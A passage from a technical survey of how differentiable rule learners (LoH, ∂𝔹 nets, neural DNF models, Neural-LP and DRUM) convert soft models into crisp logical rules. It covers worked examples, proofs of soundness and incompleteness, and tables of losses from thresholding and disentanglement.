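3. It divides the scores by a constant, the temperature, and applies the sigmoid function. Only the positive score gives a weight above 0.5.

The earlier choice between the father, mother and brother rules had softmax weights of 0.48, 0.45 and 0.07. With the same raw scores, no noise and a temperature of 1, the new weights are 0.508, 0.492 and 0.131. The father and mother rules are still nearly tied, but the soft model and the crisp rule now agree. For a mother, the soft model outputs 0.492, which counts as "no", and the father rule also gives "no".

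The design makes a wrong choice visible during training, when gradient descent may still be able to fix it, but it does not ensure that the choice is correct. Here the formula would also need room for both rules, as in [father, false] OR [mother, false] OR [brother, false].

The noise comes from the Gumbel distribution. At a scale of 1, each option gets the highest score with a probability equal to its softmax weight. The father rule would score highest in about 48% of training steps, the mother rule in 45% and the brother rule in 7%, so the system keeps trying all three. After training, the system switches off the noise and picks the rule with the highest raw score.

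The two ways of replacing the choice operator have the same meaning after rounding, but they don't train equally well. Suppose a long AND contains the choice [r, true], where r is a rule that might be worth including. An example where r is true gives no reason to prefer either option. The conjunctive version then has a value near 1, so it doesn't affect the minimum and its weight doesn't change. The disjunctive version has the value max(w, 1 − w), which may well be the minimum, and training may then change the weight anyway. In Bizzaro and Daniele's tests on artificial data, the conjunctive version gave better scores and faster training inside an AND, and the disjunctive version did so inside an OR.

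Bizzaro and Daniele also compared LoH with ∂ILP on an invented task, predicting wildfire risk from a synthetic aerial image and seven yes-or-no facts such as wind and low humidity. In one version, the systems had to find the true rule's three parts among 15 candidates, while an image network learned to recognize forest and dry vegetation from the risk labels alone. LoH did better than ∂ILP in every version that required learning logic, and its leads were largest in those with the most possible rule sets. The comparison is not entirely fair to ∂ILP, because Bizzaro and Daniele had to modify it heavily before it could do the task.

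### Results on twelve tables of data

The broader test used the 12 classification datasets on which the product-logic MLLP loses some of its score when converted to rules. MLLP randomly rounds some of its weights during training to reduce that loss. The macro F1 scores below are averages over ten runs:

| Dataset | Classes | MLLP, soft | Rules from MLLP | LoH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess endgames | 18 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
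| Letter recognition | 26 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Adult incomes | 2 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Telescope signals | 2 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Bank marketing | 2 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Mean of all 12 | | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

LoH roughly matches MLLP's rules on the bank data, the one dataset where conversion helped MLLP. On chess, where conversion hurt MLLP most, LoH avoids conversion loss but still scores lower than MLLP's converted rules, because its model was worse to begin with.

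LoH beats MLLP's rules on five datasets, ties on four and loses on three. An ordinary neural network has the highest mean, 0.89, but produces no rules. Most of LoH's shortfall comes from chess and letter recognition, the two datasets with the most classes. Without them, the means are 0.87 for MLLP, 0.86 for its rules and 0.87 for LoH.

Bizzaro and Daniele suspect that their treatment of many classes is the cause. When there are more than two classes, they also apply the shift to the class outputs, so that only the highest one stays above 0.5. The theorem doesn't cover this model either, because subtracting a mean is not a Gödel operation. For example, if the formulas for two classes have the values 0.9 and 0.7, the shift picks the first class, but both values round to true, so the crisp formulas alone leave a tie. The theorem therefore guarantees a lossless conversion only on the seven datasets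 with two classes. On the other five, Bizzaro and Daniele report a single score for LoH and no separate score for the crisp formulas.

The rules also differ in length. On the two-class datasets, Bizzaro and Daniele restricted both MLLP and LoH to formulas made of ANDs joined by OR, and counted the ANDs. MLLP's rules were shorter on five of the seven datasets. But they averaged 119 ANDs on bank marketing, compared with 14 for LoH, and 74 on the telescope data, compared with 31 for LoH.

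### Tic-tac-toe from pictures

In the tabular tests, the inputs were already yes-or-no values. Bizzaro and Daniele also tried a task in which the system had to learn its own symbols. Each square of a finished tic-tac-toe board was a picture of a handwritten digit, with 0 for X, 1 for O and 2 for a blank. The only label was whether X had won. An image network turned each picture into three values between 0 and 1, and the rule learner took all 27 values from the board as inputs. The correct rule is an OR of eight ANDs, one for each winning line.

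To read the learned rules, Bizzaro and Daniele named each output of the image network after the digits for which its average value was above 0.5. An output that was high for zeros and twos but low for ones became "not O". They then scored the named rules as well as the complete system. The F1 scores are averages over 30 runs:

| Model | With the image network | Named rules |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.91 | – |
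| Logic gate network | 0.96 | 0.37 |
| MLLP, OR of ANDs | 0.80 | – |
| MLLP, AND of ORs | 0.94 | – |
| Rules from MLLP, OR of ANDs | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Rules from MLLP, AND of ORs | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| LoH, OR of ANDs | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| LoH, AND of ORs | 0.95 | 0.99 |

On average, the logic gate network's rules did no better than always predicting the more common result, which scores 0.39, although the soft network was among the best. MLLP lost 0.02 to 0.04 when it was converted with its image network still attached. LoH had the best rules, and its OR-of-ANDs version found the completely correct formula in 4 of 30 runs.

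LoH's score rises from 0.97 to 0.99 with the named rules, presumably because they no longer depend on the image network, which sometimes misreads a digit. Because of this difference, the rise is not a negative discretization gap, and a score of 0.99 doesn't mean that the named rules match the complete system on 99% of boards.

### A second lossless design: ∂𝔹 nets

Connectives other than Gödel's can also keep their meaning under rounding. An AND does so if its output is above 0.5 when both inputs are, and below 0.5 when either input is. Wright (2023), in *∂𝔹 nets*, uses this freedom to design connectives that respond to all their inputs.

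His method, margin packing, starts from the Gödel value and moves it part of the way across the gap between that value and 0.5. How far it moves depends on the average of all the inputs. For AND, let m be the smaller input and a the average. Then

- if m is above 0.5, the output is 0.5 + a · (m − 0.5);
- otherwise, the output is m + a · (0.5 − m).

For 0.6 and 0.7, m is 0.6 and a is 0.65, so the output is 0.565 and rounds to true, as it should. Raising the 0.7 to 0.9 raises the output to 0.575, whereas the plain minimum would stay at 0.6. The output cannot cross 0.5 because it uses only a fraction of the gap between m and 0.5. For OR, m is the larger input instead of the smaller one.

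However, the extra signal can be weak. In this example, the gradient for the larger input is 0.05, compared with 0.6 under the product. It falls to zero as m approaches 0.5, where a small change could alter the rounded answer.

Wright also needs a node that learns whether to negate its input. It computes 1 − w + x(2w − 1), which equals 0.5 + 2(w − 0.5)(x − 0.5). The result is above 0.5 exactly when w and x are on the same side of 0.5, so the node keeps the input if w rounds to 1 and negates it if w rounds to 0.

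Majority votes also keep their meaning after rounding. If a node sorts its inputs and takes the middle one, the result is above 0.5 exactly when more than half of the inputs are. Writing a majority of 50 inputs with AND and OR would need more than 100 trillion clauses.

To classify handwritten digits, Wright's network rounds its last layer's outputs and then counts the votes for each class. The soft and crisp networks get the same counts, which avoids the ties that can occur between LoH's class formulas. Rounding has no useful gradient, so training ignores the rounding step when it passes the error back.

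The nets reached 93.9% accuracy on a small dataset of iris flowers, against 93.8% for an ordinary neural network. On a logic task with 40% of the training labels flipped, they reached 97.9% against 95.4%. But on MNIST they reached only 94.0%, against 98.6% for a two-layer neural network. Wright attributes the MNIST result to the model being too small, since a larger one did not fit in his graphics card's memory.

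A program can be exactly equivalent to its model and still be hard to read. In a toy problem, a net had to choose between a T-shirt and a coat from five yes-or-no facts about the weather and whether the person was outside. Even after simplification, the learned program adds up points. It requires at least 11 for the T-shirt, counting 4 if it is not very cold, 4 if it is not cold, 3 if it is warm or 1 if it isn't, and so on.

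### What exact rounding leaves out

The theorem compares the soft model on soft inputs with the crisp rules on rounded inputs. If the inputs come from an image network, the network's outputs must be rounded for each picture. Naming the outputs by their averages, as in the tic-tac-toe test, is a further approximation. An output that averages 0.9 on zeros may still be 0.3 for one badly written zero. That square then counts as "X" in the rule, but the model's input for it rounds to false.

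The tabular datasets avoid this problem by rounding in advance. Bizzaro and Daniele cut numerical columns into ranges and gave each range or category its own yes-or-no column, which turned the 16 columns of the bank data into 88. The discretization gap doesn't measure any detail lost at this stage, as with clauses dropped before training.

Both designs are also propositional. They can learn "if the soil is dry, water the plant", but not a rule about grandparents that holds for any X, Y and Z. Bizzaro and Daniele suggest adding "for some" and "for all" to LoH as large ORs and ANDs over every possible substitution. The theorem would still hold for a finite set of objects, since these ORs and ANDs are only longer formulas. But the formulas can become very large, since a rule with three variables has a billion substitutions in a dataset of 1,000 people.

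Finally, rounding preserves decisions but not confidence. Outputs of 0.51 and 0.99 both become "yes", so a doctor who reads the crisp rules cannot tell a borderline case from a clear one. Restricting the rules to yes-or-no values may also reduce accuracy. In *What Do Differentiable Rule Learners Need?*, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026) generated rules at random and trained only the rules' weights. This method was more accurate than every published differentiable rule learner they tested.

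Their own system, FLARE, adds up points from each rule in proportion to how true the rule is. On 42 datasets, its macro F1 was about 8 to 12 points (out of 100) higher than that of the other rule learners compared. These results compare whole systems, so they don't show how much accuracy any one model would lose without its weights. But they suggest that a system can convert to crisp rules without loss and still be much less accurate than weighted rules can be.

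## Weighted nodes that stand for several rules at once

A Gödel AND treats all its conditions alike, so it rounds to an ordinary AND. Other models learn a weight for each condition, so a node can be true even when a minor condition fails. One such node can stand for several ordinary rules, and turning it into a single rule changes what it does.

Neural disjunctive normal form (DNF) models consist of weighted nodes that stand for several rules at once. A formula in disjunctive normal form is an OR of ANDs, such as "(dry soil and no rain forecast) or drooping leaves".

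### How a node weighs its conditions

Cingillioglu and Russo (2021), in *pix2rule*, introduced the model. A layer of soft AND nodes feeds a layer of soft OR nodes. Truth values run from −1 (false) to 1 (true), negation changes the sign, and any value above 0 counts as true. Each node computes

output = tanh(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + β), where β = δ · (largest |w| − sum of all |w|).

The x's are the inputs and the w's are the learned weights. The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1 without changing its sign. During training, δ moves from near 0 to 1 for an AND node or −1 for an OR node, because the model may learn nothing if β has its full strength from the start.

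A positive weight stands for the condition that the input is true, and a negative weight for the condition that it is false. If every input is exactly 1 or −1, the formula reduces to a comparison of weights:

- **AND node:** The sum inside tanh is the largest weight minus twice the total weight of the conditions that fail (ignoring signs). The node is true when the failed conditions weigh less than half the largest weight.
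- **OR node:** The sum is twice the total weight of the conditions that hold, minus the largest weight. The node is true when these conditions weigh more than half the largest weight.

If all the weights have the same size, these are the ordinary AND and OR. Cingillioglu and Russo derived β for that case, then replaced the shared weight with the largest one because trained weights differ in size. As a result, an AND node with unequal weights can still be true when a condition with a small weight is false.

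### From weights to rules

The conversion first prunes the network, setting to 0 any weight that barely affects the score. It then applies a threshold τ, tuned on validation data and usually shared by the whole network. Every weight whose absolute value exceeds τ becomes 6 or −6, keeping its sign, and every other weight becomes 0. After a second round of pruning, each AND node gives the body of one rule, and each OR node collects the rules for one conclusion.

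The value of tanh(6) is within about 0.00001 of 1. If an AND node's non-zero weights are all 6 or −6 and f of its conditions fail, the sum inside tanh is 6 − 12f. This sum is 6 when every condition holds and −6 or lower otherwise, so the node behaves exactly like its rule on yes-or-no inputs. Any loss must therefore come from the earlier step, which may change weights of 0.8 and 5 to the same value, 6.

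### Where thresholding failed

Cingillioglu and Russo first tested the model on deciding whether a graph contained any of several patterns. At the hardest level, the true rules had about 51 conditions on average. Thresholding lowered median accuracy only slightly, from 1.00 to 0.99. When they flipped 15% of the facts in the training graphs, thresholding raised accuracy at the easiest level from 0.89 to 1.00, probably because the pruning steps used clean validation data and removed wrong weights.

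The results were much worse on pictures of simple shapes, where an image network had to learn the inputs while the DNF model learned the rules. On one task with 5,000 training pictures, thresholding lowered median accuracy from 0.96 to 0.51, about the level of guessing. The thresholded models consistently beat guessing only where the soft model's accuracy was at least 0.99. Cingillioglu and Russo attribute the poor results to the difficulty of learning inputs and rules together, and to the "fragility of thresholding weights".

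Baugh, Cingillioglu and Russo (2023), in *Neuro-symbolic Rule Learning in Real-world Classification Tasks*, found a similar failure without images. Their model had to name a bird's species from attributes such as the colour of its crown. They scored it with the Jaccard index, which is 1 if the model names only the right species and ½ if it also names one wrong species.

| Species | Soft model | Pruned and retrained | Thresholded |
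|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 25 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.935 |
| 50 | 1.000 | 0.975 | 0.641 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.978 | 0.630 |
| 200 | 1.000 | 0.948 | 0.225 |

The researchers had cleaned the data so that all birds of a species had the same attributes, which makes the perfect scores in the second column less impressive. It also makes the fall to 0.225 more striking, since the rules had to distinguish only about 200 descriptions. Baugh and colleagues think that thresholding cannot keep the species mutually exclusive when there are many of them.

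They also trained the model to label reports about space shuttles, each of which can have several labels. Thresholding and the steps around it changed macro F1 by 0.03 or less on four of the five versions of this task, but on the version with 15 labels the score fell from 0.177 to 0.097. With all 22 labels, the score was 0.094 both before and after, but the model had scored about 0.45 earlier in training. Its score collapsed once δ had passed about half its full size. Most of this drop came from making the nodes behave like logic during training, so the discretization gap doesn't measure it.

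### One node, three rules

An example from Baugh, Perreault and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Neural Disjunctive Normal Form Models*, shows what thresholding can do to a single node. A trained AND node has the weights

[−6, −2, −2, 2, −6].

The node's heavy conditions are that inputs 1 and 5 are false. Its light conditions are that inputs 2 and 3 are false and input 4 is true. Half the largest weight is 3, so the node is false if either heavy condition fails. If both heavy conditions hold, the node is still true when one light condition fails, because the failed weight of 2 is below 3. It is false when two light conditions fail, because their weights add up to 4.

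There are 32 possible yes-or-no inputs. If input 1 or input 5 is true, the node and both thresholded rules are false. The other eight inputs are:

| Light conditions that hold | Number of inputs | Sum inside tanh | Node | Rule at τ = 0 | Rule at τ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 6 | true | true | true |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | true | false | true |
| 1 | 3 | −2 | false | false | true |
| 0 | 1 | −6 | false | false | true |

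The node is true for 4 of the 32 inputs. A threshold of 0 keeps all five conditions, and the resulting rule is true for only one input. A threshold of 2 keeps only the heavy conditions, and that rule is true for eight. On yes-or-no inputs, the first rule is sound for the node but incomplete, and the second is complete but unsound. Other thresholds don't help, because any value below 2 gives the first rule, any value from 2 to just below 6 gives the second, and 6 deletes every condition.

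In fact, no single AND of conditions can match this node. Each of inputs 2, 3 and 4 is true in some of the four cases and false in others. A rule that covers all four cases cannot mention any of these inputs, so it can only test inputs 1 and 5, and then it covers at least eight cases. Three rules together match the node exactly:

- c ← not a₁, not a₅, not a₂, not a₃
- c ← not a₁, not a₅, not a₂, a₄
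- c ← not a₁, not a₅, not a₃, a₄

Baugh and colleagues call a node entangled if no single logical formula of the usual kind can replace it. Whether this happens depends on how the weights compare. Suppose the heavy weights stay at 6 and the three light ones share some other size:

| Size of each light weight | Light conditions the node requires | Rules needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | all three | 1 |
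| 1.5 to just below 3 | at least two | 3 |
| 1 to just below 1.5 | at least one | 3 |
| below 1 | none | 1 |

Thresholding can be exact in the first and last rows but not in the two middle ones. A common remedy is a training penalty that is zero only when a weight is 0, 6 or −6. Baugh and colleagues report that entangled nodes often still appear.

### Splitting a node into exact rules

Their method, disentanglement, replaces each entangled AND node with several crisp ones. The simplest version works as follows:

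1. **Splitting:** For every yes-or-no input that makes the node true, write a rule containing all of the node's conditions that hold for that input. The example has four such inputs, so it gives one rule with five conditions and three rules with four.
2. **Subsumption:** Delete any rule whose conditions include all the conditions of a shorter rule. The shorter rule is true whenever the longer one is, so the longer one is redundant. This removes the rule with five conditions and leaves the three rules above.
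3. **Reconnecting:** Link each new node to the same OR nodes as the old one, with the same weights.

The split rules are true for exactly the inputs that make the node true. Each such input satisfies the rule written for it. Conversely, suppose a rule written for input p is also true for another input q. Then every condition that holds for p also holds for q, so the conditions that fail for q weigh no more in total than those that fail for p. Since the node is true for p, it is also true for q.

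Listing all the inputs is slow, so the algorithm searches for exclusion sets instead. An exclusion set is a set of conditions that a rule can leave out because their weights add up to less than half the largest weight. A condition that weighs half the largest weight or more cannot be in one, so the search covers only the lighter conditions. It tries larger and larger sets and keeps those to which no other condition can be added. Each set it keeps gives one rule, which contains all the conditions outside the set. In the example, half the largest weight is 3. Each light condition forms an exclusion set by itself, and any two together weigh too much, so there are three sets and three rules.

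Some OR nodes give an AND node a negative weight, which means they use its negation. The algorithm then writes rules for the inputs that make the AND node false and links these rules to the OR node with a positive weight. The example node would produce five rules, one for each of the two heavy conditions failing alone and one for each pair of light conditions failing together.

The proof shows that the split rules are faithful to each AND node when the inputs are exactly true or false. It doesn't cover inputs in between, such as the outputs of an image network, or the OR layer, which is still thresholded in most versions of the model. The whole rule set may therefore depart from the whole model.

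### Losses on ten datasets

Baugh and colleagues trained models on ten datasets and converted each model both ways. The last four datasets describe networks of genes, and the task is to predict which genes will be active at the next step. The table gives the soft model's F1 score and how far each conversion lowered it, averaged over 5 to 18 runs:

| Dataset | Soft F1 | Loss from thresholding | Loss from disentanglement |
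|---|---|---|---|
| Monk (logic puzzle) | 1.000 | 0.076 | 0.008 |
| Breast cancer | 0.718 | 0.050 | 0.003 |
| Mushroom | 1.000 | 0.316 | 0.029 |
| Diabetes | 0.882 | 0.031 | 0.021 |
| Car evaluation | 0.963 | 0.122 | 0.027 |
| Covertype (forests) | 0.859 | 0.036 | 0.043 |
| ARA (flower genes) | 1.000 | 0.085 | 0.007 |
| Budding yeast | 1.000 | 0.159 | 0.007 |
| Fission yeast | 1.000 | 0.141 | 0.013 |
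| MAM (mammalian cells) | 1.000 | 0.045 | 0.005 |

The mean loss from thresholding falls from 0.106 to 0.016, so entangled AND nodes appear to account for most of that loss on these datasets. The largest improvement is on Mushroom, where the loss also varied widely between runs.

The breast cancer and Covertype rows need some caution. For breast cancer, a separate list of scores in the same paper gives the rules 0.765, above the soft model's 0.718. Five runs with large differences between them are too few to tell whether conversion helped or hurt. For Covertype, the separate list implies a loss of 0.036 for the extracted rules, the same as for thresholding. Even if the loss is 0.043, the two methods differ by only 0.007, about the sum of the two standard errors.

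Still, disentanglement didn't help on Covertype as it did elsewhere. Baugh and colleagues suggest that the task is more complex and that the proof doesn't apply to it. A neural network turns the raw measurements of the forest into the inputs of the AND nodes, and these inputs can lie anywhere between −1 and 1. In the breast cancer and diabetes models, the inputs are also soft, but each stands for a simple comparison, such as "this measurement is above 58.7", which training gradually sharpens towards a yes or no.

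The rule sets stayed manageable after nodes were split. They had between about 4 and 48 rules on average, compared with 18 to 31,394 branches for decision trees trained on the same data. But splitting did make one published rule set for budding yeast harder to read. It uses three rules to express that a gene becomes active when at least two of three conditions hold, and for another gene it has 13 rules with four conditions each.

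### OR nodes and run time

The remaining losses come partly from OR nodes that respond to how true an AND node is. Baugh and colleagues give an example in which an OR node has a weight of 3.43 for one AND node and 1.28 for another. For one input, the first AND node outputs −0.52 (false) and the second 0.54 (true). The sum inside the OR node's tanh is about

3.43 · (−0.52) + 1.28 · 0.54 + 1.28 = 0.19,

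so the OR node is true. Rounding the two outputs to −1 and 1 changes neither from true to false, but the sum becomes −3.43 + 1.28 + 1.28 = −0.87, and the OR node becomes false. The soft model was using the fact that the first AND node was only mildly false.

A further penalty during training pushes the outputs of AND nodes towards −1 and 1, but cannot guarantee that they reach those values. The researchers also tried splitting the OR nodes in the same way as the AND nodes. This did worse than thresholding them, presumably because the proof requires exact inputs and the OR nodes don't receive them.

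The other limit is run time, which grows exponentially with the number of inputs that a node uses. For example, a node might have one weight of 6 and 20 weights of 0.28. The node still holds if ten of the 20 low-weight conditions fail, because their weights total 2.8, but not if eleven fail, because the total is then 3.08. There is one rule for each way of leaving out ten of the 20 conditions, or 184,756 rules. A faster algorithm would not help, because the exact answer in this form contains that many rules. Pruning more weights before the conversion would reduce the number of rules, but it could change the node. The run time affects only the conversion, so the soft model can be as large as before.

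### Policies and probabilistic rules

Thresholding can do more harm when the rules control an agent, because one wrong action can stop the agent from finishing a task. *Neural DNF-MT* (Baugh, Dickens and Russo, 2025) trains DNF models by reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. The model is the agent's policy, which determines its action in each situation. Each OR node stands for one action, and a softmax turns the nodes' outputs into probabilities.

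In one task, an agent has to walk down a corridor with three doors. Of 32 training runs, 26 produced a policy that reached the end, and 25 of those converted to rules that took the shortest route. The remaining policy failed at thresholding. Its OR node for opening a door had weights of 1.29, 0.76 and 4.33 for three AND nodes. In one situation, only the AND node with the weight of 0.76 was true, which was far too little to make the OR node true. After thresholding, all three weights were 6, so any one AND node was enough. The rules then selected turning right and opening a door at the same time.

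Baugh and colleagues trace the problem to the largest weight in the formula for β. With weights of 3, 1 and 1, an AND node remains true if one of the conditions with weight 1 fails, because the sum inside tanh is 3 − 2 = 1. If β used the smallest non-zero weight instead, the sum would be 1 − 2 = −1, and the node would be false. On yes-or-no inputs, every AND node would then be an ordinary AND whatever its weights, and a threshold of 0 would convert it exactly. But they found that models were easier to train with the largest weight in the formula, so they kept it.

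Their partial way out is to threshold only the AND layer. For each combination of true and false AND nodes that can occur, they write a rule that lists the probability of every action. Such rules make sense when the best policy involves chance. For example, in a corridor where one cell secretly swaps left and right, an agent that sees only the walls cannot tell which cell it is in. One learned policy has two rules:

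- If there is a wall on the left only, go right with a probability of 0.959 and left with a probability of 0.041.
- If there is no wall on either side, go left with a probability of 0.581 and right with a probability of 0.419.

These rules lose nothing in the OR layer, because they record the probabilities that the OR layer produces. The AND layer can still lose information. The table gives the average total reward per episode, where higher is better:

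| Task | Soft policy | Probabilistic rules |
|---|---|---|
| Short corridor, only walls visible | −9.34 | −9.61 |
| 5-cell corridor, only walls visible | −14.21 | −15.36 |
| 11-cell corridor, only walls visible | −17.43 | −17.36 |
| Blackjack | −0.068 | −0.099 |
| Taxi | 7.42 | 7.60 |

In Blackjack, the share of games won fell from 42.2% to 40.8%. The soft policy preferred a different action from a reference policy in about 20% of situations, and the rules did so in about 28%, so the conversion must have changed the preferred action in at least 7%.

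The average Taxi result looks like an improvement, but it includes some failures. In this task, the agent has to pick up a passenger and drive to a hotel within 200 steps. When the converted policies always took the most probable action, they never reached the hotel from an average of 3.3 of the 300 possible starting positions.

Probabilistic rules and disentanglement can be used together. For the car and Covertype datasets, the disentanglement loss was measured on models that split their AND nodes and kept the weights in their OR layer. On the car data, this reduced the loss from 0.122 to 0.027.

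However, probabilistic rules can be very hard to use. One Blackjack policy has 201 of them, and each lists which of 37 AND nodes are true and which are false. The researchers wrote the rules in ProbLog, which took an average of seven seconds to work out one move with a smaller Blackjack program of 58 rules. One Taxi episode was still unfinished after 30 minutes.

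## Rule scores that add up matches: Neural-LP and DRUM

A neural DNF node adds up the weights of its conditions. Neural-LP and DRUM, two systems that learn rules from large collections of facts, also add up each rule's matches in the data. Ordinary Datalog rules ignore extra matches, so they cannot always reproduce what these models do.

Both systems work on knowledge graphs, which are collections of facts that each link two things, such as contact(alice, bob). Most knowledge graphs are incomplete, and the systems try to predict the missing facts.

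### How the models score a missing fact

Yang, Yang and Cohen (2017), in *Differentiable Learning of Logical Rules for Knowledge Base Reasoning*, introduced Neural-LP. It learns chain rules, in which each condition starts where the previous one ended:

diagnose(X, Y) ← contact(X, Z), diagnose(Z, Y)

Under this rule, a person has any disease that one of their contacts has. Each match is a path through the graph from X to Y.

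The system finds paths by multiplying matrices. Every relation has an adjacency matrix, with a row and a column for each thing in the graph and a 1 wherever the relation holds. Suppose Alice has been in contact with Bob and Carol, who both have flu. If the order is Alice, Bob, Carol, flu, the calculation goes as follows:

1. The vector for Alice is (1, 0, 0, 0).
2. Multiplying it by the matrix for "contact" gives (0, 1, 1, 0), which stands for Bob and Carol.
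3. Multiplying that by the matrix for "diagnose" gives (0, 0, 0, 2).

The 2 in the last position means that two paths lead from Alice to flu.

To learn which relations to follow, the model uses a weighted sum of all the matrices at each step. Suppose the weights are 0.7 for "contact" and 0.3 for "sibling" at the first step, and 0.9 for "diagnose" and 0.1 for "contact" at the second. Multiplying out the brackets gives the chain contact–diagnose a weight of 0.63 and the chain sibling–diagnose a weight of 0.27. With 100 relations and three steps, 300 weights cover a million chains. The result for a pair (x, y) is

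score(x, y) = sum over all chains of (weight of the chain) × (number of paths of that kind from x to y).

Yang and colleagues use these scores to rank possible answers. To get yes-or-no predictions, the user also needs a threshold, β, and the model predicts a fact if its score is above β.

*DRUM* (Sadeghian, Armandpour and colleagues, 2019) changes Neural-LP's design in two main ways. Neural-LP allows shorter chains by letting each step use a weighted mix of all the earlier results. DRUM instead adds an identity relation that links every entity to itself, so a step in the chain can stay at the same entity. DRUM also adds up the scores of several sub-models, because a single one can give large weights to wrong rules.

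For example, these are two good rules for "uncle":

- uncle(X, Y) ← brother(X, Z), father(Z, Y)
- uncle(X, Y) ← husband(X, Z), aunt(Z, Y)

One sub-model can give the two correct rules for "uncle", brother–father and husband–aunt, a weight of 0.25 each by putting 0.5 each on "brother" and "husband" at the first step and 0.5 each on "father" and "aunt" at the second. But this also gives 0.25 to the chain brother–aunt, which would wrongly label some fathers as uncles of their own children. With two sub-models, each can hold one correct rule.

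Sadeghian and colleagues asked two computer science students to read each system's rules in order of confidence and stop at the first wrong one. For "father", "sister" and "uncle", the students accepted 5, 10 and 6 of DRUM's rules before the first error, compared with 2, 3 and 6 of Neural-LP's. But a wrong rule with a large weight is part of what the model computes, so deleting it to correct the list's claims about families can make the list a less accurate description of the model.

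### Reading rules off the weights

The usual extraction method builds chains one step at a time:

1. It starts with an empty chain, which has a score of 1.
2. At each step, it extends every chain with every relation and multiplies the chain's score by that relation's weight. For Neural-LP, it also multiplies by the weights that link each step to earlier ones.
3. At the end, it keeps every chain whose score is above a second threshold, γ, and writes it as a Datalog rule.

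Yang and colleagues describe the weights as confidences in many rules at once, not as an approximation to one rule, so they don't round the weights when the model makes predictions. They did not intend the extracted rules to replace the model, and running those rules as ordinary Datalog discards the confidences.

Wang and colleagues give an example of what can go wrong. A DRUM model has one sub-model, with a weight of 1 on "contact" at the first step, 1 on "diagnose" at the second, and zeros elsewhere. Alice's score for flu is therefore the number of her contacts who have flu. Because the prediction threshold β is 1.5, the model diagnoses her with flu only if at least two of her contacts have it. The extraction method gives the chain a score of 1 · 1 = 1.

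| Contacts with flu | Model's score | Model | Rules with γ below 1 | Rules with γ of 1 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no | no | no |
| 1 | 1 | no | yes | no |
| 2 | 2 | yes | yes | no |
| 3 | 3 | yes | yes | no |

No value of γ reproduces the model. If γ is below 1, the method keeps the rule, which diagnoses flu after a single infected contact. The method keeps no rule if γ is 1 or more, including γ = β = 1.5, which leaves the model's diagnoses unexplained.

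The method also overlooks two other sums, even when each chain has only one match:

- **Different chains for the same conclusion:** If two chains have weights of 0.4 each and β is 0.6, the model predicts the fact when both match. Neither chain passes a γ of 0.6.
- **Different versions of the same chain:** In a two-step DRUM model, a one-step rule can stand still either before or after its step. If each version has a weight of 0.25, the model adds them to get 0.5, but the extraction method takes the larger one, 0.25.

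Datalog could express both cases. A longer rule could require both chains, and a better scoring method could add up the two versions. The counting of matches is harder to fix.

### Soundness from the threshold, but no completeness

Tena Cucala and colleagues proved for Neural-LP, and Wang and colleagues for DRUM, that the extracted rules are sound whenever γ is at least β. If an extracted rule derives a fact, the rule has at least one match, which adds at least the rule's score to the model's total for that fact. Nothing else can lower the total, because none of the weights are negative. Since the rule's score is above γ, the total is above β, and the model predicts the fact too.

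This guarantee does not hold when γ is below β. If a model has one rule with a weight of 0.5 and β is also 0.5, a single match is not enough for a prediction, but any γ below 0.5 keeps the rule. Thresholds tuned for accuracy, like those in the RuDaS comparison, therefore do not guarantee soundness.

Completeness fails more deeply. Both papers prove that some models have no faithful Datalog program at all. The argument works for the flu model:

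1. Suppose that some Datalog program agrees with the model on every dataset. Alice has been in contact with Bob and Carol, who both have flu. The model predicts that Alice has flu, so the program must derive it. We can assume that the program never mentions Carol by name, since a program contains only finitely many names and we can choose another.
2. Now replace "Carol" with "Bob" throughout the data. The four facts collapse into two: Alice has been in contact with Bob, and Bob has flu.
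3. Every rule that fired before still fires, because a variable that stood for Carol can now stand for Bob. Datalog has no way to require that two variables stand for different people. The program therefore still derives that Alice has flu.
4. The model now finds only one path, so it doesn't predict flu. The program and the model disagree, which contradicts the assumption.

The proof doesn't depend on how the program was obtained, so a better extraction algorithm cannot solve the problem. It also doesn't require a threshold above 1. Tena Cucala and colleagues use a rule with a weight of 0.5 and a threshold β of 0.75, which again requires two matches.

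### How much of the model the rules recover

A model that can count matches might rarely do so in practice. Both research groups therefore measured what share of a trained model's predictions the extracted rules derive. They set γ equal to β, which gives the largest rule set the theorem guarantees to be sound.

The experiments used 12 datasets, four versions each of FB15K-237 (general facts from the Freebase database), NELL-995 (facts gathered from the web) and WN18RR (links between word meanings in the WordNet dictionary). The test data contain things the model did not see in training.

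For Neural-LP with chains of up to three steps, Tena Cucala and colleagues found that the rules often derived less than 3% of the predictions on the Freebase and NELL datasets, and typically 5% to 30% on WordNet. The share depends on the threshold β. On the four Freebase datasets, it was 1.0% to 4.2% at β = 0.001 and 0.09% to 0.21% at β = 0.01. At β = 0.5, the rules derived nothing on any of the 12 datasets.

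The shares are low because the score of a three-step rule is a product of seven weights, most of them below 0.5, and 0.5⁷ is about 0.008. Few rules can pass a threshold of 0.01 on their own, but the total score can still pass it because the model adds up many weak matches.

For DRUM, with three sub-models and chains of up to two steps, Wang and colleagues found the following percentages:

| Dataset | β = 0.0001 | β = 0.001 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 |
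|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freebase v1 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Freebase v2 | 6.2 | 5.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Freebase v3 | 5.1 | 3.7 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Freebase v4 | 5.0 | 5.2 | 3.9 | 5.9 |
| NELL v1 | 4.1 | 6.2 | 6.1 | 5.2 |
| NELL v2 | 5.9 | 6.2 | 6.3 | 0.0 |
| NELL v3 | 5.8 | 6.1 | 6.1 | 3.1 |
| NELL v4 | 5.7 | 4.1 | 5.7 | 1.7 |
| WordNet v1 | 5.9 | 5.3 | 5.7 | 3.8 |
| WordNet v2 | 5.8 | 5.7 | 4.6 | 5.9 |
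| WordNet v3 | 6.1 | 5.9 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| WordNet v4 | 5.8 | 5.6 | 4.5 | 4.8 |

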